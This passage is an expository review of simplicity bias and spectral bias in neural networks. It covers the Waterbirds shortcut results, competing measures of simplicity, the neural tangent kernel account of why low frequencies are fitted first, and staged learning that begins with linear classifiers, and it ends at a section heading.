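# Simplicity bias and spectral bias in neural networks, and where they mislead

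## What it means for a network to prefer simple functions

A neural network "prefers" simple functions in the sense that training produces them sooner or more often than others. Simplicity bias is the tendency to arrive at simple functions among the many that fit the training data. Spectral bias, also called the frequency principle, is the narrower tendency to fit the slowly varying parts of the target earlier in training than the quickly varying parts. Both matter because the training data alone do not determine a network's outputs on new inputs. A bias towards simple functions helps when the true rule is simple, but does harm when the true rule is complicated or when a simple rule merely happened to hold in training.

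### Networks, training and tests

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called weights. Its input might be the pixel values of a photograph and its output a score for "waterbird". The most common building block is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which computes max(0, w·x + b). It adds a constant to a weighted sum of its inputs, then returns the result if positive and zero otherwise. On a graph, one unit is a straight line with a bend. Layers of many units give a function made of straight pieces, and with enough pieces it can come close to almost any shape.

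Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce a loss function, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct labels. Gradient descent computes which direction of change in each weight lowers the loss, then moves all the weights a small step in those directions. The usual version, stochastic gradient descent, estimates the directions from a small batch of examples at each step. One pass through the training data is called an epoch.

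Training error is the share of training examples that the network gets wrong. Test error is the share it gets wrong among examples kept out of training, and the difference between the two is the generalization gap. An in-distribution test uses new examples from the same source, in the same proportions, as the training data. An out-of-distribution test uses data whose statistics differ from those of the training data, and a network that does well on an in-distribution test can still do poorly on it.

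### Why training data leave the function open

Suppose a network's training data have output 0 at x = 0, 1 and 2. The constant function 0 fits them perfectly, and so does sin(πx). At x = 0.5 the constant gives 0 and the sine gives 1, but more data at whole numbers would never distinguish them. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that for any training set, many functions fit the data perfectly and disagree elsewhere. Something other than the data must therefore determine which of these functions the network learns, whether its architecture, its starting weights or the training procedure.

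Classical learning theory dealt with this by restricting the set of possible functions. If the set is small enough, a function that fits the training data well will probably do well on new data too. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) showed that this cannot be the explanation for large networks. They trained an image network with about 1.6 million weights on CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Without any of the usual measures against overfitting, it classified all the training images and 85.75% of the test images correctly. They then replaced every training label with a random one and trained again. The network fitted the random labels perfectly too, but its test accuracy was 9.78%, about chance for ten classes. The set of functions that training can reach is therefore large enough to include ones that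 fit random labels, yet training on the true labels still produced a function that generalizes.

In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) gave random labels to between 20% and 80% of the training examples and left the rest correct. Accuracy on held-out examples peaked before the network had fitted its training set, then declined as the network memorized the random labels. They also measured the learned function's complexity as the share of images for which an imperceptible change flips the predicted class. That share rose gradually through training, then sharply once the network began memorizing the random labels.

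These results are old for the field, but the puzzle remains. According to Sterkenburg and colleagues, the prominent answer today is that training selects simple functions from among those that fit the training data. How good that answer is depends on what "simple" means.

### The Waterbirds dataset

Much of the work on shortcuts uses a dataset called Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. The task is to say whether a photograph shows a waterbird, such as a gull, or a landbird. The researchers cut birds out of their original photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, either water (ocean or lake) or land (two kinds of forest). In training, about 95% of the birds of each kind stand on the matching background. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious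 Backgrounds*, give the counts:

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A feature is any property of the input that helps to predict the label. Here the bird is the core feature, which the task's designers intend the network to use and which still predicts the label when conditions change. The background is a shortcut feature, because it predicts the label in training but not elsewhere. A rule that uses only the background gets 4,555 of the 4,795 training images right, or 95%. In the test set, half of each kind of bird stands on each background, so the same rule scores 50%, getting every bird on its matching background right and every other bird wrong. Researchers therefore report accuracy on the worst of the four bird-background groups, which is zero for this rule, as well as the average.

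### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The claim that networks have a simplicity bias can mean three different things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. The first is that networks learn simple functions earlier in training than complex ones. The second is that the function at the end of training is simple compared with others that would fit the same data. The third, called extreme simplicity bias, is that when several features predict the label, the network responds only to changes in the simplest one.

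Waterbirds shows that a network can learn the easy feature first without relying on it exclusively. Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50, a standard image network already trained on other pictures. After one epoch, its average test accuracy was 93.8%, with the groups weighted in their training proportions, and its worst-group accuracy was 6.7%. Those figures are close to the 95% and 0% that a rule using only the background would score. After 300 epochs, the average had risen to 97.3% and the worst group to 60.0%. The network could not have reached 60% on the worst group without using the bird, although the background was still causing errors.

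Even with no counterexamples in training, the network does not rely entirely on the background. Roder and Schweighofer removed all 240 images with mismatched backgrounds from the training set and trained the same type of network. Worst-group accuracy fell from 74.9% to 33.4%, and overall accuracy on the test set was 68.4%. Both scores are low, but they are higher than the 0% and 50% that a rule based only on the background would have scored.

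Learning simple patterns first doesn't guarantee a simple final function. In the experiments with partly random labels, networks learned the simple pattern first but ended with a complicated function that had memorized the noise. A simple final function can also use more than one feature. For example, the rule "x₁ + x₂ is positive" has a straight-line boundary and uses both inputs. Networks did rely exclusively on one feature in experiments on datasets that Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) designed for *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, but each claim of exclusive reliance needs its own evidence.

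### Measures of simplicity

*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) reviews the competing definitions of "simple" in the literature and finds no consensus. Six definitions are in common use.

| Measure | What it captures | Tiny example |
|---|---|---|
| Function frequency | How fast the output oscillates as the input changes | sin(x) is simpler than sin(10x) |
| Linear pieces | The fewest straight pieces that a boundary between the classes needs | Two groups on a line need one cut; five alternating groups need four |
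| Compressibility | How far a compression program can shrink the list of outputs | A long run of zeros shrinks to almost nothing; a record of coin tosses does not |
| Sensitivity | For a function of bits, the average number of single-bit flips that change the output | On ten bits, "copy the first bit" scores 1 |
| Linear decodability | How well a weighted sum of the inputs recovers a feature | Average brightness is a weighted sum of pixels; whether two black-or-white pixels match is not |
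| Description length | Bits to state the rule, plus bits to state the labels with its help | "Water means waterbird" is short but leaves 240 exceptions |

*Neural Redshift* (Teney, Hartmann and colleagues, 2024) measures a function's frequency by evaluating the network on a regular grid of inputs, breaking the result into sine waves, and averaging their frequencies, with larger waves given more weight. A grid is infeasible for photographs with thousands of pixels, so *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) uses a stand-in called total variation, which is the sum of the absolute changes in output over small steps from one data point to another. For example, an output that goes from 0 to 1 has a total variation of 1, and one that goes 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total variation of 3. Polynomials can also replace sine waves, with degree replacing frequency. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity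 via Polynomial Representations* (2026) reports that an effective degree of this kind tracks generalization throughout training and predicts it better than sharpness does, an older measure of how steeply the loss rises around the final weights.

Sensitivity can also be measured on inputs that are not bits, for example as the share of images whose predicted label an imperceptible change can flip. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) notes that earlier studies used output sensitivity directly as a proxy for complexity, and proposes a measure based on the relative size of a function's highest derivative. Shah and colleagues introduced the count of linear pieces, which is exact on data designed for it but, as Paren observes, hard to compute on other data.

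*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) defines the total description length for a model p as L(p) + Σ −log₂ p(y|x). Here L(p) is the number of bits needed to state the model, and the sum runs over the training labels y, each given its input x. If the background rule on Waterbirds assigns 95% probability to the usual bird for each background, each of the 4,555 ordinary labels takes 0.07 bits and each of the 240 exceptions takes 4.3 bits, about 1,370 bits in all. Coin-toss guessing would take 4,795 bits. A rule based on the bird itself could encode the labels in fewer than 1,370 bits, but the rule takes more bits to state.

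The table omits the number of weights because it does not determine simplicity. The family sin(αx) has only one adjustable number, but its capacity to fit arbitrary labels has no finite limit, as Sterkenburg and colleagues recall. The values of the weights do not determine simplicity by themselves either, since doubling the weights and the constant going into a ReLU unit and halving the weight coming out of it leaves the function unchanged.

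On many functions the six measures roughly agree. Teney and colleagues found that frequency, polynomial order and compressibility are closely correlated across networks with random weights, and Paren expects the same of most functions that nobody has constructed on purpose. The standard exception is parity, which is whether the number of ones in a string of bits is odd. Its description is short, since the rule fits on one line. But flipping any bit flips the answer, so on ten bits its sensitivity is 10, the highest possible. *Frequency Principle* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) also shows that its spectrum is concentrated at high frequencies and vanishes as frequency approaches zero. Whether parity counts as simple therefore depends on the measure. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) gives a smaller example, the output list 0101…, which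 compresses very well but has high entropy because its outputs are evenly split between 0 and 1.

### Function frequency and image frequency

"Frequency" has two meanings here that are often confused. Image frequency is how fast brightness varies across the pixels of one picture, so fine plumage has a higher image frequency than open sky. Function frequency is how fast the network's output oscillates as the pixel values change. Xu and colleagues distinguish the two explicitly, and their frequency principle concerns only function frequency. In their simplest illustration, a network fitting sin(x) + sin(2x) first comes close to sin(x) alone.

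A function can have a low frequency even when it depends on high image frequencies, and vice versa. For example, a detector for a fine checkerboard texture might add up the pixels on the white squares and subtract those on the black ones. The texture has a very high image frequency, but the detector's output rises steadily as the pattern gets stronger, so its function frequency is low. By contrast, a function that returns the sine of a thousand times a picture's average brightness depends only on the lowest image frequency, but its own frequency is enormous. Spectral bias therefore does not imply that networks learn to use blurry shapes before fine detail, or that a smooth lake is easier to learn than a feather. Those claims may be true, but they need separate evidence.

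### Why the measure has to come first

If a researcher calls a feature simple because networks learn it early, the claim that networks learn simple features early is true by definition and can't be tested. Simplicity therefore has to be measured without looking at what the trained network uses. Shah and colleagues do this by building data in which the number of linear pieces is known in advance. Linear decodability can be measured before training starts. Availability, which is how easily a network can extract a feature regardless of its predictivity, also needs an independent measure. Predictivity is how often the feature alone gives the right label in training. Paren sets both with parity rules on bit strings of different lengths and a chosen amount of label noise.

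Fixing the measure of simplicity beforehand also prevents researchers from choosing an encoding after seeing the result, which can make almost any network look biased towards simplicity. Description length depends on the language used, and Sterkenburg and colleagues stress that an encoding that makes one function short can be swapped for one that makes it long. For example, a function that maps 0, 1, 2, 3 to 0, 1, 0, 1 oscillates as fast as possible along the number line, but when the inputs are written in binary, it just copies the last digit.

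Even with a well-chosen measure of simplicity, it does not follow that simple functions generalize. The classical theorems connect generalization to the size of a whole class of functions, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for the simplicity of a single function. Bounds exist for individual compressed networks, but they are tight only if the functions that fit the data are compressible in the chosen encoding, which is an assumption about the data.

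## Why low frequencies are fitted first

Frequency is the easiest of these measures to fix in advance, because a researcher can build a target out of sine waves and watch when each wave appears in the network's output. Two groups did so independently at about the same time, and both saw the low-frequency waves appear first. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues called the effect spectral bias in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2019), and Xu and colleagues, whose first paper on it dates from 2018, called it the frequency principle. The usual explanation splits a network's error into patterns that shrink at different speeds, and it predicts how much longer the network takes to fit a high-frequency wave than a low-frequency one.

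### The sine-wave experiment and its follow-ups

Rahaman and colleagues trained a neural network to reproduce a sum of ten sine waves on the interval from 0 to 1, with frequencies 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50. The training data were the sum's values at 200 evenly spaced points, and the network had six layers of 256 ReLU units. They trained it for 80,000 steps with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent that sets a separate step size for each weight. Every step used all 200 points, so the randomness of small batches did not affect the result. Every 100 steps, they broke the network's output into frequencies and divided the size of each wave by its size in the target. On average over ten runs, lower-frequency waves reached full size sooner.

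All ten waves had the same amplitude in that version. In a second version, the amplitude rose from 0.1 at frequency 5 to 1 at frequency 50. A wave's contribution to the squared error grows with the square of its amplitude, so at the start of training the highest-frequency wave accounted for about 100 times as much of the loss as the lowest-frequency one. The network still fitted the low frequencies first, so networks do not simply start with whichever part of the target would reduce the loss most.

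Rahaman and colleagues also tested a network after training it on waves of frequency 10 to 50. They moved all its weights a set distance in a random direction and measured the output's frequencies again, repeating this for 100 directions. These changes degraded the high frequencies much more than the low ones. The researchers infer that the weight settings that produce high frequencies occupy a small volume of the space of possible weights, so a random change easily moves the weights out of it.

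For images, "On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks" used an indirect test. It took two classes from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, labelled them 0 and 1, and added the wave sin(k‖x‖) to the labels, where ‖x‖ is the Euclidean norm of the image's pixel values and k sets the frequency. The networks were trained on the altered labels and tested on the original ones. Low-frequency noise made the best test score worse. High-frequency noise barely changed it, even at large amplitude, because the test loss dipped before the network had fitted the noise and rose afterwards.

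In a follow-up experiment, Rahaman and colleagues replaced the sine waves with a set of functions computed from the digits themselves, ordered from smooth to jagged. The network matched the clean labels at around step 200, when the test loss was lowest, and only later fitted the jagged noise. Arpit and colleagues had seen the same early peak in test performance with random labels. The follow-up links that peak to frequency, although on one small dataset and with noise of a convenient shape.

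Rahaman and colleagues explained this order using the geometry of ReLU networks. A ReLU network computes a function made of linear pieces, which contains all frequencies, but its high-frequency components are small. For a network with d inputs, their size falls with frequency k as 1/k^(d+1) in almost every direction, and as slowly as 1/k² in directions perpendicular to the boundaries between pieces. The number of pieces and the steepest slope limit how large these components can be. The slope depends on the size of the weights, which gradient descent increases only gradually, and Rahaman and colleagues observed the weights growing as the higher frequencies appeared. This argument explains why high frequencies come late but doesn't predict how late, as Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019) note in *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*.

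### The neural tangent kernel

The prediction comes from following the network's errors during training instead of its weights. Let f(xᵢ) be the network's output on training input xᵢ, let yᵢ be the correct value, and call the difference the residual, rᵢ = f(xᵢ) − yᵢ. The squared loss is L = ½ Σ rᵢ². Gradient flow is gradient descent with steps so small that training becomes continuous, and it changes the weights w at the rate

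dw/dt = −η Σⱼ rⱼ ∇f(xⱼ),

where η is the learning rate and ∇f(xⱼ) lists how much the output on xⱼ changes per unit change in each weight. By the chain rule, the residual on xᵢ changes at the rate ∇f(xᵢ) · dw/dt, which gives

drᵢ/dt = −η Σⱼ K(xᵢ, xⱼ) rⱼ, with K(xᵢ, xⱼ) = ∇f(xᵢ) · ∇f(xⱼ).

The function K, the neural tangent kernel, measures how much a small training step on one input changes the output on another. K is large when the same weights affect both outputs in the same way, and zero when the outputs depend on different weights.

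The equation is awkward because every residual affects every other. The way round this is to look for patterns of error that keep their shape as they shrink. These are the eigenvectors of K, which satisfy Kv = λv: applying the kernel to the pattern v only multiplies it by a number λ, its eigenvalue. Any set of residuals is a sum of such patterns. If K stays constant during training, the amount c of each pattern obeys dc/dt = −ηλc on its own, and so

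c(t) = c(0) exp(−ηλt).

A pattern with a large eigenvalue disappears quickly, and one with a small eigenvalue lingers.

An example with two training inputs shows why errors that vary sharply between nearby inputs take longest to remove. Suppose the inputs are close together, so that K is 0.505 between each input and itself and 0.495 between the two. One eigenvector is (1, 1), an error that both outputs share, with eigenvalue 0.505 + 0.495 = 1. The other is (1, −1), an error in the difference between the outputs, with eigenvalue 0.505 − 0.495 = 0.01. With η = 1, the shared error decays as exp(−t) and falls to 1% of its starting size at t ≈ 4.6. The error in the difference decays as exp(−0.01t) and takes until t ≈ 460. Every step that raises one output raises the other almost as much, so training corrects the shared error quickly and the error in the difference slowly. High-frequency functions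 change a lot between neighbouring inputs, so training fits them slowly too.

Raising the learning rate doesn't remove the gap. Training takes discrete steps, each of which multiplies the error in a pattern by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the pattern's eigenvalue. To learn the slow pattern as fast as the quick one, η would have to be 100, which would multiply the shared error by −99 at every step. Training is stable only if η is below 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue. The number of steps a pattern needs therefore depends on the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to its own, as Combette, Pustelnik and Venaille (2026) point out in *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality*.

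### How fast the eigenvalues fall

In general the eigenvectors of a kernel are not sine waves. *Spectral methods* (2026) gives sufficient conditions for them to be: the kernel must depend only on the separation between two inputs, and the data must be uniform. Basri and colleagues met both conditions by placing the inputs evenly on a circle. For a very wide two-layer ReLU network that trains only its first layer, they derived the kernel

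K(θ) = (1 + cos θ)(π − θ) / 4π,

where θ is the angle between two inputs, from 0 to π. Its value is 1/2 at θ = 0, 1/8 at a right angle, and zero for opposite points. As a function of position around the circle, this kernel has a sharp corner at its peak, and the frequency content of a corner falls as 1/k². The eigenvalues fall at the same rate, so a wave of frequency k takes a time proportional to k² to learn.

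Evenly spread data in more dimensions give a steeper fall. The rates below hold for high frequencies.

| Where the inputs lie | Eigenvalue at frequency k | Effect of doubling k on learning time |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 1/k² | 4 times longer |
| Sphere in three dimensions | 1/k³ | 8 times longer |
| Sphere in d dimensions | 1/k^d | 2^d times longer |

Basri and colleagues tested the prediction for the circle by training networks on single waves until the error fell to 5%. Learning time grew as k^1.94 for both a two-layer network and a network with five hidden layers, and as k^2.11 for a residual network, whose connections skip over layers, with ten. The deeper networks were only 256 units wide and violated the theory's assumptions, so the results are good evidence that the rate does not depend on infinite width, although the targets were very simple. In another demonstration, a network trained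 on the sum of two waves, with frequencies 4 and 14, fitted the slower wave after 50 epochs and the whole target after about 22,000. The square law predicts that the faster wave should take only about 12 times as long as the slower one, so this demonstration illustrates the order of learning better than its rate.

Real data are not evenly spread. Basri, Galun and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density*, studied how this affects learning speed. On the circle, the time to learn frequency k is proportional to k²/p, where p is the local density of the training data. They proved this for piecewise constant densities. They then trained a network on a circle whose three regions had densities in the ratio 1:2:4, and learning speeds in those regions had median ratios of 1:1.96:3.89. On a sphere, density ratios of 2, 3 and 4 gave smaller speed ratios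 of 1.76, 2.45 and 2.99, which they attribute to uneven sampling. *Tuning Frequency Bias in Neural Network Training with Nonuniform Data* (2022) extended the proof of frequency bias to nonuniform data in general.

Data density matters in practice because it affects early stopping, which means ending training before the network fits the noise. Suppose the true function is smooth and the labels carry high-frequency noise. By the time the network has learned the smooth part where data are sparse, it has already fitted the noise where data are dense, so no single stopping time suits both regions. In one example, a network took 40 epochs to fit the slow wave in the sparse half of the inputs, and by then it had fitted most of the fast wave in the dense half.

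### What strengthens or weakens the bias

In the two-input example, one pattern was learned more slowly because a training step on either input also moved the other's output. If the cross-term had been zero instead of 0.495, both patterns would have had the same eigenvalue and there would have been no bias. Narrowing the kernel, so that training on one input affects fewer of its neighbours, should therefore weaken spectral bias.

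Spectral bias depends partly on the activation function, the rule a unit applies to its weighted sum. A ReLU unit changes the output everywhere on one side of its bend. In *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Hong, Siegel and colleagues (2022) replaced ReLU with a "Hat" unit, which rises from 0 to 1, falls back to 0 and stays there, so each unit affects only a short stretch of inputs. They analysed a one-input network with n evenly spaced units that trains only its outgoing weights. With ReLU, the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue grows as n⁴, which is on the order of 100 million for 100 units. With suitably scaled Hat units, the ratio stays bounded as n grows.

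They tested this on sin(x) + sin(3x) + sin(5x), using networks with 8,000 units and 201 training points. Networks with ReLU units learned the slow waves first, as did networks with tanh units, a smooth S-shaped alternative, but the Hat network did not. The Hat network also started from larger random weights, with a standard deviation of 0.8 against 0.1 for the others, so the activation function was not the only difference. The result still shows that not all neural networks have spectral bias.

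Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which learn the shape of their activation functions during training, also have a weaker spectral bias. *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) reports that their kernel eigenvalues fall more slowly with frequency and that they fit fast oscillations in a few iterations. It also reports that training can become unstable and that very fine-grained activation functions can amplify noise.

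Smooth activation functions strengthen the bias toward low frequencies, because their kernels have no corner at the peak and so have eigenvalues that fall faster than those of ReLU. In *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I*, Ghosh, Kumar and colleagues (2026) used this bias to find certain correlation functions, which describe how quantities at different points of a physical system vary together. They gave small networks only a symmetry that the function must obey, its behaviour near one end and its value at a single point, which infinitely many functions satisfy. Networks with smooth units recovered the known functions to within a few percent, while ReLU networks gave rougher and less accurate ones. Independent measures of smoothness indicated that the physically correct functions are among the smoothest that meet the conditions, which is why a bias toward smoothness happens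 to lead to the right answer in this problem.

Depth changes the bias at moderate frequencies but not at high ones. In their 2020 paper, Basri and colleagues computed kernel eigenvalues for networks of different depths and found that at high frequencies the eigenvalues fall at the same rate regardless of depth. At lower frequencies they fall more slowly for deeper networks, so deep networks, unlike shallow ones, should learn frequencies 6 to 10 almost as fast as 1 to 5.

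A smaller detail of the architecture can even break the order. If the units of a two-layer ReLU network have no added constant (the b in max(0, w·x + b)), the network cannot represent odd frequencies of 3 or more on the circle, so it learns frequency 4 but never frequency 3. Basri and colleagues proved this and confirmed it by experiment in 2019. Adding the constant restores the usual order.

Finally, the bias depends on the shape of the data in input space. Rahaman and colleagues placed 1,000 training points along a closed curve in the plane, either a circle or a flower, and trained a network to fit waves that oscillated 20 to 200 times around the curve. The more petals the flower had, the more easily the network learned the fast waves. Accuracy also rose with the number of petals when the task was to classify points into two classes defined by a single wave.

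A function can oscillate rapidly along a curve while varying slowly across the plane that contains it. On a flower-shaped curve with 20 petals, for example, distance from the centre is a smooth function of position, but it rises and falls 20 times in one trip round the curve. A network can therefore produce rapid oscillation along the data from a slowly varying function of its inputs. If photographs lie on a similarly folded surface, labels that change quickly along that surface may still be easy to learn, and nobody can tell whether they are from the labels alone.

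### Low frequency as a special case

Whether the patterns in the derivation are sine waves depends on the data and the kernel. Combette and colleagues argue that the bias is towards the principal modes of the dataset, the patterns that account for most of the variation among its examples. They analysed fully connected networks in the limit of infinite width and then infinite depth, with starting weights at the critical size where signals neither die out nor lose the differences between inputs. In that limit, the neural tangent kernel becomes proportional to the correlation between the network's responses to two inputs. For inputs of moderate size, this is close to the correlation between the inputs themselves, so the network learns fastest the patterns along which the data vary most.

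Their example turns the usual order around. Each input is a single number, which a first layer converts into many sine waves with frequencies scattered around a value μ with spread σ. The eigenvalue at frequency ω is then proportional to

exp(−(ω − μ)²/2σ²) + exp(−(ω + μ)²/2σ²).

With μ = 0, the eigenvalue is largest at ω = 0, which gives ordinary spectral bias. With μ = 10 and σ = 2, the eigenvalue at frequency 10 is about 130,000 times the eigenvalue at frequency 0, so the network learns the frequency-10 component long before the constant one. The derivation assumes that the kernel stays fixed and that the activation function is bounded and differentiable, like tanh but not ReLU. Under these assumptions, the network learns low frequencies first only when the data it receives vary mostly at low frequencies.

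*The Dynamics of Spectral Bias in Operator Learning* (Ainslie, Lai and Chattopadhyay, 2026) studies networks that map one function to another, in this case the source term of a differential equation to its solution. It shows that when the model is a single matrix, the error in each frequency component shrinks as exp(−σ²t), where t is training time and σ² is the variance of that component in the training inputs. If the inputs contain all frequencies equally, the model learns them all at the same rate. If the inputs are smooth, it learns the low frequencies first, because the data contain little of the high ones.

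They also describe an effect that researchers can mistake for spectral bias. Their fully connected nonlinear networks ended training with nearly the same absolute error at every frequency. But the true solutions had much smaller waves at high frequencies, so dividing the error by the size of the target made it look as if the networks had failed specifically at high frequencies. For example, suppose the error is 0.001 everywhere and the target's wave at frequency k has size 1/k². The relative error is then 0.1% at k = 1, 10% at k = 10 and 90% at k = 30, even though the network has not learned any wave more slowly than another.

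This criticism applies to any report of spectral bias that gives only relative errors for a target with weak high frequencies, such as most smooth physical data. It does not apply to the original experiment by Rahaman and colleagues. They also divided by the target's amplitude, but their high-frequency waves were as large as the low-frequency ones in the first version and larger in the second. A uniform error would therefore have looked the same at every frequency in the first version and smallest at high frequencies in the second.

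A high frequency can also be missing because the model cannot produce it. Wang and Gu (2026), in *General Frequency Principle for Linear Approximation Classes*, study models that add up fixed functions and train only the weight on each. They split how fast such a model corrects a given frequency into two factors: how much of that frequency the fixed functions can represent, and how quickly training finds the part they can. Longer training helps only with the second. They prove that the model fits lower frequencies first under certain conditions on the functions, but stress that the general principle does not imply this order in every case.

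### Where the fixed-kernel picture stops

The equation for the residuals holds at every moment of gradient flow, for a network of any size. The exponential decay also requires K to stay constant throughout training. K is exactly constant only in the limit of infinite width with suitably scaled weights, where each weight barely moves during training, a regime called lazy training. For networks of finite width, the 2020 proof by Basri and colleagues requires the number of units per layer to grow at least as the 24th power of the number of training points. The experiments show that far narrower, ordinary networks can also follow the predicted rates, but the proof doesn't account for this.

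In most practical networks the kernel changes during training, because the network learns new internal features and its outputs come to depend on the weights in new ways. *Spectral Reach* (2026) compares networks that learn features with models that train only a final layer on top of frozen features. The feature-learning networks made progress on patterns with small eigenvalues that the frozen models could not learn, and their kernels changed in a way that supported continued learning. Eigenvalues computed before training can therefore make a pattern look harder to learn than it is. *Spectral Bias Reduction in Local Gated ReLU Architectures* (2026) argues that fixed-kernel analyses also give little practical guidance on how to change a network of ordinary size.

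The optimizer also matters, because Adam rescales the step for each weight, which changes the kernel. Ainslie and colleagues dealt with both problems by including Adam's rescaling in the kernel and computing it over the last steps of training. This explains the error that remains at that stage, but they make no claim about rates fixed at the start. The evidence that networks learn low frequencies first thus extends well outside the lazy regime, but the exact exponents have been confirmed mainly on simple targets.

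### Spectral bias in image classifiers

Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, tested for spectral bias in modern image networks. Their first method extended the MNIST test to the ten classes of CIFAR-10. They moved part of each label's probability from the correct class to the others, by an amount that varied as a wave over the space of images. They then compared the network's loss on clean test labels with its loss on test labels carrying the same wave. A gap between the two losses shows that the network has begun to fit the wave. The networks fitted the slowest waves almost at once and the fastest not at all within 250 epochs, so these classifiers also have the bias. Wider networks fitted a given wave more readily.

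That last finding is compatible with the analysis by Hong and colleagues, in which the bias of ReLU networks grows stronger with width, because the two measure different things. Hong and colleagues compare the smoothest function a network can represent with the most jagged, and adding units lets the network represent more jagged functions. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues hold the frequency fixed and compare how easily networks of different widths learn it.

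The second method leaves the labels unchanged. The researchers gradually blended one test image into another through 50 to 100 intermediate images, recorded the network's output for each, and calculated the share of the output's variation above a set frequency. On CIFAR-10, they used 200 pairs within each class and 200 pairs for each combination of two classes. During training, this share rose on paths between classes and fell on paths within a class.

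Across six CIFAR-10 models, the more accurate networks showed the same pattern, with higher frequencies between classes and lower ones within each class. The gap between the two also widened when the researchers raised accuracy with more training data, better data augmentation (altered copies of the training images), or self-distillation, in which a network trains on the outputs of an earlier copy of itself. Overall, the better networks had learned functions of higher frequency. A smoother function is therefore not always better, because a good classifier changes quickly where the class changes and stays flat elsewhere.

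Part of that result is true almost by definition. A network that is confident about both endpoints of a path between classes has to switch its answer somewhere along it, and a sudden switch contains high frequencies. The fall in frequency within classes is therefore more informative, but it is also less consistent. On ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes, the frequency within classes fell during training for some networks, such as ResNets, but rose for others, though more slowly than the frequency between classes. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues suspect that the variety within ImageNet classes is responsible, and the output of a ResNet-50 did vary faster within the more diverse classes. Another limitation is that the blended images, such as an even mix of a dog and a ship, are unlike anything the network would meet in use.

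Fridovich-Keil and colleagues also examined how function frequency interacts with image frequency, by making the label wave vary along one chosen image pattern at a time. At a fixed function frequency, networks fitted the wave most easily when the pattern had a low but nonzero image frequency. Natural photographs vary most along such patterns, so the result agrees with the density effect that Basri and colleagues derived and with the later argument about principal modes. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues list two other possible causes, the weakness of high image frequencies in natural pictures and the convolutional design of the networks, but their experiment does not distinguish between these causes.

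## Learning in stages, from linear rules to finer structure

We can rank what a network learns by frequency, or by the complexity of the data statistics its predictions depend on. The average brightness of one pixel is a simple statistic, how two pixels vary together is more complex, and an edge involves many pixels at once. By this measure too, networks tend to use the simple statistics first. When training starts from small weights, this learning can happen in separate stages, in each of which the loss barely moves for a long time and then drops.

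### A linear classifier comes first

A linear classifier adds up the pixels with fixed weights and compares the total with a threshold. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, measured how much of a network's early performance such a classifier can account for. Comparing accuracies would not be enough, because two classifiers can each be 80% accurate and make their mistakes on different images. They used mutual information instead. I(F; Y) is the number of bits that the network's predictions F provide about the labels Y. I(F; Y | L) is the number of bits that F adds for someone who already has the linear classifier's predictions L. The difference,

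μ(F; L) = I(F; Y) − I(F; Y | L),

is the part of the network's performance that the linear classifier explains. If F is just a noisy copy of L, the second term is zero and L explains everything.

The measure needs a baseline, because any two accurate classifiers have some overlap. Suppose F and L are each right on 80% of a balanced dataset and their errors are unrelated. Each provides 0.28 bits about the label, and together they provide 0.46. F therefore adds 0.18 bits to L, which leaves μ = 0.10, or 34% of F's performance. So Nakkiran and colleagues compared each linear classifier with an unrelated classifier of the same accuracy. The last two columns give the share of the network's performance that each explained at the step when the network first did as well as the linear classifier.

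| Task | Accuracy of linear classifier | Share it explained | Share an unrelated classifier explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, digits 0–4 or 5–9 | 87% | 79% | 52% |
| CIFAR-10, animal or object | 75% | 80% | 31% |
| CIFAR-10, first or last five classes | 58% | 74% | 2% |
| Synthetic data with a wavy boundary | 80% | 74% | 27% |

The third row has the largest gap but is the least independent test. Many linear classifiers do equally well on that task, so the researchers picked one by training it to imitate the network. In the other rows, they trained the linear classifier on the true labels, and it still explained far more than the baseline.

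After this first phase the network became more accurate than any linear classifier, but μ stayed about level, even once the network had fitted every training example. This means the network continued to get right what the linear classifier got right. The researchers found a similar progression beyond linear rules when they compared an 18-layer network with networks of two, four and six layers. Each shallower network explained nearly all of the deep network's performance at first but a smaller share later, though the phases were less distinct for the four- and six-layer networks.

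They also proved, in a toy model, that memorizing noise need not destroy the simple rule. Each input has one coordinate that matches the label with probability 1 − p, and a second nonzero coordinate in a random position among very many. With few enough training examples, no two share that position. A linear model can then memorize the mislabelled examples through coordinates that are almost always zero in new inputs. If it starts close enough to the simple rule, it reaches 100% accuracy on the training data and matches the simple rule's accuracy of 1 − p on new data.

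Early in training, the network agrees with a linear classifier on inputs like the training data, but the network itself need not be linear. In one of the paper's illustrations, its decision boundary is strongly curved everywhere else.

### Means and covariances before finer statistics

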